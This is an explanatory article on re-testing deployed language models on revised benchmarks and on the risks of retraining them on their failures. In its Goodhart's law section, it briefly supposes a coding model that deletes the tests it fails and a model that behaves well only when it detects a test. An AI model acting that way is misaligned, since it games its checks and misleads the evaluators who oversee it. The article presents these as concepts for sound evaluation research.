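# Re-evaluating a deployed AI model on updated benchmarks and retraining it on the failures

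## The evaluation and retraining loop

After releasing a large language model, developers learn from new tests or from users where it still behaves badly, train it further, and replace the deployed version with the retrained one. Much of the testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a deployed model scores lower on a revised benchmark than its predecessor did on the old one, the obvious remedy is to train it on whatever it got wrong. This usually raises the score, but it is much harder to establish whether the model's behaviour has improved.

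OpenAI went through this loop in the autumn of 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3 snapshots (fixed versions of a model's weights and settings) of ChatGPT's default model. After launching GPT-5, the company built two new test sets, one for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania and one for unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the model's responses to distress. On the mental health set, the share of answers that broke no OpenAI policy rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The headroom closed, meaning the share of the distance from the starting score to a perfect score that training gained, was (0.926 − 0.273) / (1 − 0.273), or about 90%.

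That jump is very large, but OpenAI deliberately built the new sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, so 0.273 does not mean that the August model failed nearly three quarters of users in distress. The company also does not report how closely its training data resembled the test cases. Other scores changed much less, and a few fell slightly. For example, accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, went from 0.46 to 0.44.

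### The standard, the benchmark and the score

For example, a team might want its assistant to correct users' false claims. This is the standard, meaning the behaviour a developer or user wants. It covers every false claim a user might make, in any language, in passing or as the main point, which is more than anyone can test. The team therefore writes a number of messages that contain a false claim, decides what counts as a correction, and counts how often the assistant makes one. The messages (the items) and the scoring rule make up the benchmark. The benchmark samples the standard without defining it, and the score estimates how well the model meets the standard.

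Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into the phenomenon its makers want to measure, a task, a metric, and the claim they draw from the result. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A benchmark's construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how far its score supports the claim about the phenomenon. As an example of a failure that is easy to miss, Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

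A model's accuracy on a benchmark can also differ from its accuracy on similar questions outside it. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have produced a different score. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across similar questions. Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy covers only the kinds of question that the benchmark's writers thought to include.

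The score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and time limits used to run the model. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that details as small as token spacing can shift performance a lot, and that a failure may come from a broken harness or an ambiguous task. When the answers are free text, another model, called a judge, often grades them instead of a human, and judges have their own biases. In *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to keep scoring criteria and graders the same whenever they compare results. A benchmark edition is one fixed combination of items, scoring rule and way of running the model,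 so changing the judge creates a new edition even if every question stays the same.

### Training, release and re-evaluation

A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large corpus. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, using three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a grader or a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Retraining a deployed model usually means more post-training, since starting again from raw text would cost far more.

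Whatever the method, the developer needs to keep some data apart. The developer uses training data to change the model's weights, validation data to choose among several trained versions, and test data to measure the chosen version. Validation and testing should use different items because the best score among twenty versions on any one set is partly due to luck. A held-out set therefore consists of items kept away from both training and the choice between trained models. If test items or close copies of them get into the training data, the test is contaminated, and its score may reflect recall more than skill. A stricter check uses a fresh parallel set, which consists of new items that people write to the benchmark's specification after the team has fixed its training data.

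Evaluation and training often share tools. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's launch, quotes OpenAI's account of its work against sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. This is a reasonable way to train, but it makes a later good score from the same grader weaker evidence that the model is less sycophantic.

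Before release, a developer compares the candidate with the model already in service. El Filali and Bedar liken this to unit testing in software, because the absolute score matters less than whether something has broken. A sensible set of tests looks for errors in both directions, since a model that refused everything would do perfectly on harmful requests. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* covers compliance with harmful requests and also over-refusal, which means declining harmless ones, such as a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also took de-identified conversations with the previous model and had the new model write its own version of the last reply.

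After release, users supply material for the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a factuality test made of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged errors. Any such evaluation produces a set of failed cases, which are items on which the grader marked the model's answer wrong or unacceptable. Retraining on the gap is further training aimed at those cases or at the kinds of case they represent.

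### Why benchmarks change

The most common reason to replace a benchmark is that models already score at or near the maximum. OpenAI announced with GPT-5 that recent models handled its standard set of requests for disallowed content almost perfectly, so the set no longer gave a useful signal and OpenAI would publish results on a harder one instead. Easy items saturate first, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), so an ageing benchmark contains fewer and fewer items that tell good models apart, and its score, though still correct, carries less information.

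Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They count a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest level observed. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. Identical scores give 1, a gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

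The figure of 29 depends on a modelling choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced each benchmark's number of items with its square root, so a benchmark of 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. This inflates the standard errors considerably. When they used the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band of saturation. It is therefore safe to say that many popular benchmarks separate the best models poorly, but less safe to say that nearly half do. The study also found no meaningful difference between public and private test sets, though it included only four private ones.

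A saturated benchmark may still be useful to a team that only wants to catch regressions. A model that scores 99% has almost no room to improve, but a drop to 90% would be alarming.

Some benchmark items also turn out to be faulty. For example, OpenAI traced one of GPT-5.5's scores to requests to translate disallowed text, which do not violate its policies. Items also leak, and later models may have trained on them.

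Benchmark answers can become outdated as the world changes. Suppose an item gives the assistant a point for correcting a user who names the wrong person as mayor. If that person wins the next election, the correction becomes wrong, but the assistant still gets the point.

Finally, people's expectations of a model change. OpenAI's mental health set is an example, since the company had decided to set a higher standard for its models in conversations with people in distress. In August 2026 it added evaluations against standards specific to teenagers.

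Benchmark drift is any change over time in what a score means, whether it comes from new items, new scoring or models' exposure to the test. OpenAI's August 2026 update warns that policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not treat scores from earlier system cards as directly comparable.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A blunter, popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens, using G for the goal and M for the measure that stands in for it.

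The regressional variant arises from noise alone. If M = G + noise, selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the top scorer should expect that model's true ability to be somewhat below its score. If true ability and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, the team should expect half of the winner's lead over the average to be luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild harm, whereas errors with heavy enough tails can reverse the relation, so that a higher M goes with a lower G among the very highest values of M.

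In the extremal variant, optimization pushes a system into a region where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary assistants, those that correct users more often may well be more accurate. But an assistant trained to object in nearly every reply will start "correcting" people who were right. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that the problem is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

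The causal variant arises when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but making answers longer does not make them more informative. OpenAI now addresses this worry on HealthBench, a test of health advice, by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

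Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose aims differ from the evaluator's. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might delete the ones it fails. A model could also recognize when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave well only then.

These labels are easy to apply too freely. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the four variants as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism. A score that rises without better behaviour would fit several of them.

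### From 92% to 78%: an invented case

In the example of the invented team and its assistant, an earlier snapshot, M1, scored 92% on edition A of the team's benchmark of false claims. The team has since revised the benchmark. The current snapshot, M2, scores 78% on edition B, failing 220 of its 1,000 items. The team proposes to train M2 on the 220 failures and then run edition B again.

If the items were a random draw from all items of their kind, the standard error of M2's score would be about 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 81%. An unlucky draw of items for edition B could therefore hardly explain the whole 14-point drop. But the drop is between two different models' scores on two different tests, so the team can't yet conclude that the assistant has become worse at anything.

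The proposed retest has a flaw too. A model that memorized acceptable answers to the 220 items and kept its other 780 passes would score 100%. It would have closed all the headroom, and it might still let the next user's false claim go by. Before training anything, the team has to answer some questions:

1. Is M2 worse than M1, or did the items, the judge or the harness change?
2. How many of the 220 answers are really wrong?
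3. Which cases should go into training, and which must stay out so that the team can measure the result?
4. What result on unfamiliar items would show that the retrained model corrects false claims more often, and has not just learned edition B?
5. What could get worse in exchange? Will the model start contradicting users who are right?
6. How will the team find out whether the assistant behaves differently with real users?

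## Finding out why the score changed

Four changes could explain why M2 scored 78% on edition B when M1 scored 92% on edition A. The model may have changed, so that M2 lets through false claims that M1 would have corrected. The items may have changed, for instance if edition B has more claims that users make only in passing, or if some of the new items are faulty. The standard may have changed, perhaps because the team used to accept a gentle hint and now wants the assistant to say plainly that the claim is wrong. Or the harness or the scoring may have changed while the standard stayed the same. A stricter judge would lower the score, and so would a lower limit on answer length that cuts replies off before they reach the correction.

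The remedy depends on the cause. If the length limit lowered the score, the team should raise the limit and keep the model unchanged. If M2 is worse than M1, the team can look for the training run that caused the decline, or put M1 back into service. If the standard has risen, the team never trained either snapshot to meet it, so retraining is the natural next step.

A lower score on a revised benchmark can also reflect a problem that existed before the revision. Suppose edition A was entirely in English and edition B adds messages in Spanish. M2 may miss false claims in Spanish that M1 would have caught, which is a real decline. Or both snapshots may miss them, and edition A had no items that could reveal it. The fault is worth fixing either way, but the team has reason to suspect its last round of training only if M2 is worse than M1.

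### Both snapshots on both editions

If the team still has M1, it can run both snapshots on both editions. In the invented example, this gives four scores:

| | Edition A | Edition B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 92 | 82 | −10 |
| M2 | 89 | 78 | −11 |
| Change from M1 to M2 | −3 | −4 | |

The drop from 92 to 78 can be split in two ways. Changing the model first lowers the score by 3 points, and then changing the benchmark edition lowers it by another 11. Changing the edition first lowers the score by 10 points, and then changing the model lowers it by another 4. Neither order is more correct, so the team averages them and attributes (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5 of the lost points to the model and (10 + 11) / 2 = 10.5 to the benchmark. Game theorists call this average over orders the Shapley value. It also works for more than two changes, though three changes require eight runs.

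The change from M1 to M2 accounts for only a quarter of the drop. M1 would have failed 180 of edition B's 1,000 items, and most of M2's 220 failures are probably the same items, so retraining on M2's failures would mainly teach the assistant to do things it never did well.

The 10.5 points still combine the effects of changes in the items, the standard, the scoring and the harness. Scoring is the easiest to separate, because the team can give M1's saved answers on edition A to the new judge without running M1 again. If the 92% falls sharply, the grading has become stricter, either because the standard changed or because the new judge is just harsh. To find out which, someone has to read the answers that passed before and fail now, and decide whether the team meant to stop accepting them. To isolate the harness, the team can run M2 on edition B with the old prompts and limits.

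### Pairing and noise

The 4-point gap between M1 and M2 on edition B could be partly luck. Because both snapshots answered the same items, the team can compare them item by item. Let b be the number of items that M1 passed and M2 failed, c the number that M1 failed and M2 passed, and n the total number of items. The difference in scores is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Items that both snapshots passed or both failed add very little to the uncertainty.

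Here b − c is 40. If the team treated the two scores as independent, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points and the 95% interval for the decline would run from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. If the snapshots' results differ on only 100 items, with M2 alone failing 70 and the other snapshot alone failing 30, the paired standard error is 1.0 point and the interval narrows to about 2 to 6 points. The decline is then very likely real, though its size is still uncertain.

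Pairing also uncovers changes that cancel out in the total. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, yet 27.9% of its answers changed.

Some answers change even when the model does not. Chen and colleagues measured this by running the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 twice each on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. From March to June, 27% of the model's opinions changed, which is well above this run-to-run variation.

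The noise can be larger when a model takes a long series of actions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The invented assistant writes short replies, so its scores probably vary less, but the team should run M1 twice on edition B before treating the 4-point difference as real.

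### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues gave both snapshots of each model the same prompts on eight tasks, at a low randomness setting, and scored the answers in the same way, so only the model differed. Even with this clean comparison, people disagreed about what the results meant.

The prime-number result attracted the most attention. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime, half of them about primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the model to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, in answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it mostly wrote just a yes or a no. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%. The gap shrinks from 33 points to 9, which indicates that much of the decline came from GPT-4 following the instruction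 less often.

A result on programming depended on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues submitted the models' answers to 50 easy problems directly to an online judge, which runs the code and checks its output. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had added formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When the researchers submitted only the code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The June snapshot was therefore better for people who copy code out of a chat window, but worse for developers who feed the output straight into another program. Those developers have a legitimate complaint, because the prompt had asked for code only.

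In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a change in a model's behaviour does not mean it has lost a capability. They say a model gets most of its capabilities from its first, expensive round of training, and later fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them. In their view, the apparent collapse in GPT-4's mathematics was largely a change in its default guess. The first version of the study had asked only about primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that were not prime, the March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite.

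The March snapshot still scored 84% in the later version of the study, which included composite numbers. The choice of numbers probably explains why Narayanan and Kapoor got a different result. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March snapshot could spot those. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. On an ordinary mix of numbers, the June snapshot behaved worse because it called 98.7% of them composite, but neither test shows that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

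Whether an ability is suppressed or lost affects the choice of remedy, since a new prompt may bring back a suppressed ability, but a lost one needs further training. The distinction matters less for deciding whether the model meets the standard, because an assistant that could correct a false claim but doesn't has still failed the user. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that users may notice little difference between the two. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

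### A new test set for ImageNet

New test items can lower every model's score even when their writers try hard to match the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new 10,000-image test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for nearly a decade to compare image classifiers. They repeated the original procedure, drawing on the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and giving crowd workers nearly the same instructions. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points across the models, and the model that scored best on the old set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the models' ranking barely changed.

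To explain the drop, they divided the difference between a model's error rates on the two tests into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

S is the old test set, S′ is the new one, and D and D′ are the wider populations of images they were drawn from. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which grows when researchers tune models against the old test. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, a systematic difference between the kinds of image in the two sets. The last bracket is sampling error, which is only about one point with 10,000 images.

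Testing a single model can't show whether its score changed because researchers had fitted it to the old test or because the new data are different. Comparing dozens of models helps. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test, later models' gains should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues instead found that each point gained on the old set was worth about 1.1 points on the new set, and concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

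They then showed how easily this could happen by building three test sets from the same pool of candidates. The sets differed in how many crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its category, and they checked the labels in all three by hand. Compared with the original test, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. The rule for selecting images, which most teams would never think to record, moved the score by about 14 points, as much as the invented team's entire drop.

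Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern would look the same if fitting to the test set had caused the same drop in every model's score. Their conclusion also doesn't automatically apply to language models, which may have been trained on the test items themselves.

Recht and colleagues also sketch a simple model of why a harder test might preserve the ranking. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulties of a test's images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of a right answer to an image of difficulty τ is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

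accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If two tests have the same spread of difficulty, moving to the harder one subtracts the same amount from every model's Φ⁻¹(accuracy). This is meant as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it helps in reading the invented team's table. M1 fell from 92% to 82%, a drop of 0.49 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Subtracting 0.49 from M2's value on edition A predicts 77% on edition B, and M2 scored 78%. So although M2 lost 11 points on the new edition and M1 lost 10, the team has no evidence that M2 is unusually bad at the new material.

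### Time and memory limits

Harness effects can be just as large. Terminal-Bench tests a model on command-line tasks, such as compiling a program, each with a time limit. *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, hamel.dev's note on a talk by Will Brown and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that multiplying the time limits by five raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 46.3% to 60.97%. The note is second-hand and does not name the model, so the figure is best taken as an indication of how large such an effect can be.

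Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat the time limit as part of the test. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why they removed a submission that seemed to have earned first place. The company behind it had allowed 30 minutes for every task, when most had a limit of five. It reran its agent with the proper limits and came first again, and only that rerun could show that the extra time had not decided the ranking.

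Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how computing resources affect a benchmark score. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same harness and tasks. The strictest setting killed a task as soon as it exceeded its specified resources, and the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

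These extra resources made the test more reliable at first, then easier. With up to three times the specified resources, the share of tasks that crashed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than it would by chance, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The model could now install large packages and run memory-hungry programs that the stricter limits had prevented. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have matched and documented their setups.

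Terminal-Bench has since gone through several editions, and its scores have moved in both directions. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for edition 2.1. Nine had depended on outside software that later changed, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution. Most of the model and agent pairs the team compared scored higher on the new edition without being retrained. The top entry on the 2.1 leaderboard reached 83.8%. Edition 3.0 had 74 tasks, and the best result in its announcement was 34.4%. For edition 4.0, the team set an eight-hour limit for every task, so the leading models now rarely run out of time.

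The team advertised the new tasks as harder, so nobody would take the fall from 84% to 34% to mean that AI agents had got worse. A fall from 92% to 78% after a seemingly routine revision is much easier to misread.

### A new standard for old models

When a standard is new, evaluators can apply it to older models as well. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*. They wrote a rubric with nine dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10, and applied it to 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. One dimension, advice restraint, measures whether a model refrains from offering solutions when the user wants to be heard. In each test conversation, one model played the user for three turns and another graded the replies.

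Advice restraint held steady or improved in most of the 26 steps from one generation to the next, but it fell by 2.44 points (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17) from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. It fell by no more than half a point in any other step. A permutation test over all the steps and dimensions, which accounts for picking out the largest of many differences, put the probability of such a fall by chance below 0.005. The average over the nine dimensions fell by only 0.32, partly because GPT-5 had improved on others, such as recalling what the user had said earlier, so a team that watched only the average would probably have missed the decline.

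The same rubric also revealed a weakness that older tests had not measured. Leading models averaged 8.28 on advice restraint, compared with 9.60 on safety. Huang and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call advice restraint the lowest-scoring dimension across the whole frontier. In their table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher on advice restraint than on any other dimension shown, and GLM-5 scores higher on it than on most.

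GPT-5 could still hold back. When Huang and colleagues instructed it to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice, its score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction applies here too. A team in this position could try changing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, before retraining.

The size of the effect depends on the judge. With two other judge models, the same instruction improved scores by 1.67 and 1.50 points, less than half as much. On real support conversations, the judges' scores correlated only moderately with the participants' own ratings, at about 0.40. The decline in restraint as scored by judge models seems solid, but it is unclear how much a person in distress would notice it. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that training for helpfulness caused the decline.

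### When the old snapshot is gone

All of these comparisons need the old model, and evaluators outside the company that made it may no longer have access. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months. A provider can also put an updated model behind the same name, so the name doesn't reliably identify the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

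If the invented team had deleted M1 but kept edition A, it could still run M2 on edition A and get 89%. Using this one of the two routes, the team would attribute 3 points of the drop to the model and 11 to the benchmark, which is close to the averaged answer. This split would be badly wrong if edition A's items had leaked into M2's training data. M2 might then score 92% on edition A even if it had become worse, and the team would blame the benchmark for the whole drop. The team should also have its current judge mark M1's saved answers again, so that the same judge marks both snapshots.

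Another substitute is a reference model whose weights anyone can download and keep. The team can run it on both editions to estimate how much harder edition B is, then adjust M1's old score accordingly. The estimate is less reliable if different tasks are difficult for M1 and the reference model, so several reference models are better than one.

Exam boards face a similar problem when different pupils sit different papers each year. They usually solve it by repeating some questions, called anchor items, across papers. If edition B keeps some of edition A's items unchanged, the team can compare M2's answer to each one with M1's recorded answer, without running M1 again.

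To compare scores on the rest of the two editions, test designers use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, apply it to machine learning by treating models as the test-takers. In its three-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

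P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination a sets how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones, and c is the chance of guessing the item correctly. For an item with a = 1.5, b = 0 and c = 0, a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly and a model of ability 1 has an 82% chance.

The formula depends only on the gap between θ and b, scaled by a, so the zero point and unit of the ability scale are arbitrary. If a team fits two editions separately, they will have different scales, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Linking converts one scale into the other using the anchor items, which have a difficulty estimate on each. A simple method sets θ_B = K·θ_A + L, where K is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on scale B divided by their standard deviation on scale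 A, and L is their mean difficulty on scale B minus K times their mean on scale A. The team can then convert M1's ability on edition A to edition B's scale and predict the score M1 would have got on edition B.

This takes far more data than the invented team has. Two snapshots are far too few to estimate the difficulty of a thousand items, so the team would need results from many other models on each edition. The formula also assumes a single ability, so a model like GPT-5, which got worse at holding back advice while improving in other ways, would appear roughly unchanged. If a benchmark covers several kinds of behaviour, each kind needs its own anchors and scale.

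Linking also assumes that the anchors have not leaked. If M2 saw them in training, it will answer them better than its ability warrants. Its estimated ability will then be too high, the new items will look harder than they are, and the team will attribute a real decline in ability to the change in benchmark. The team can look for anchors whose difficulty has shifted far more than the others', which may mean that a few have leaked or that their correct answers are out of date. If all the anchors leaked, however, they would become easier together, which would look the same as a more capable model. The team therefore has to keep the anchors private from the start, because their scores alone may not reveal a leak.

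## Checking failed cases for faults in the benchmark

Most of the invented team's drop from 92% to 78% came with edition B, and some of it may be due to faulty items. An item may have an out-of-date answer, omit information needed for a correct reply, or accept only one wording. The judge may also reject a good reply to a sound item. In all these cases, the item is counted among M2's 220 failures even though the fault is not in M2, and a team that trains on all 220 also trains on these errors.

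### Why faults gather among the failures

Even a few faulty items can make up a large share of a good model's failures. Let f be the share of items that are faulty, p the chance that the judge marks the model wrong on a faulty item, and q the chance that it does so on a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the share of failures that come from faulty items is

P(faulty | failed) = f·p / (f·p + (1 − f)·q).

Suppose 50 of edition B's 1,000 items are faulty and the judge marks M2 wrong on all of them. Then f is 0.05 and p is 1. M2 also fails 170 of the 950 sound items, so q is 0.179. The formula gives 0.05 / 0.22, so faulty items make up 23% of the failures, more than four times their share of the whole benchmark.

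The share of failures caused by faulty items grows as the model improves. A model that failed half of the sound items would have 525 failures, and the same 50 faulty items would make up less than 10% of them. A model that failed only 19 sound items would have 69 failures, 72% of them due to faulty items.

Without the 50 faulty items, M2 scores 780 out of 950, or 82.1%, and 170 failures on valid items remain. If M1 also failed all 50, M1's score rises from 82% to 86.3%. The faults would then explain part of the drop between editions, but the gap of about 4 points between the snapshots would remain.

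Evidence for this concentration comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real software bugs. In each task, a model receives some code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check its fix. The tests come from the developers' original fix, so they may check details missing from the description. In one task, a date-picking tool crashes when someone enters an enormous year. According to the description, the fix only has to stop the crash, but to pass the test, the tool must also return exactly "0-0-0".

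Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI judges look for such tests and counted a task as flagged only if both objected. The judges flagged 23% of all tasks, 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best entries on the public leaderboard had solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those entries had solved.

To check whether the judges were simply flagging hard tasks, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the disputed requirements and then retested 2,186 failed fixes. Of these, 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed. Some of the 61% are probably wrong fixes that passed only because the test was weaker, but the difference suggests that many of the fixes should have passed originally.

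### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by cleaning up the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research institute's own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the 500 tasks were still faulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, prompted by slowing progress at the top of the leaderboard. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test imported a function by a name that did not appear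 in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description had not requested. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, all of which a strong model often failed, and faults are more common among such tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The share for the full benchmark could be higher, since the auditors did not examine the other 362 tasks, but even 16% is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

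OpenAI also found that some of the tasks and their solutions had been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a particular new parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning cited the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the task's ID.

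GPT-5 had the answers while it questioned the models, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI's stronger claim, that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, is plausible, but the audit does not measure this.

Faulty items can even help expose this kind of leak. An assistant that always did the right thing would score 95% on the unrepaired edition B. If M2 scored 98% after retraining, it would have given the expected answer to at least 30 of the 50 faulty items, most likely because it had learned those answers.

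### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks after processing the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then put these tasks through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers judged each task and OpenAI sent disagreements for further review. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

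These percentages, unlike the 59.4%, are shares of the whole public set. They could be too low, since neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit a requirement, tests that check too little, and prompts that mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

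*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) went further and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Of the repaired tasks, 223 needed changes only to their grading files, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary, so the total does not show that two thirds of the benchmark was giving wrong results. But some repairs made a large difference. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expected the names without their ".app" ending. No model had solved the task in the earlier runs, but all five systems tested solved it after the researchers added that requirement to the instructions.

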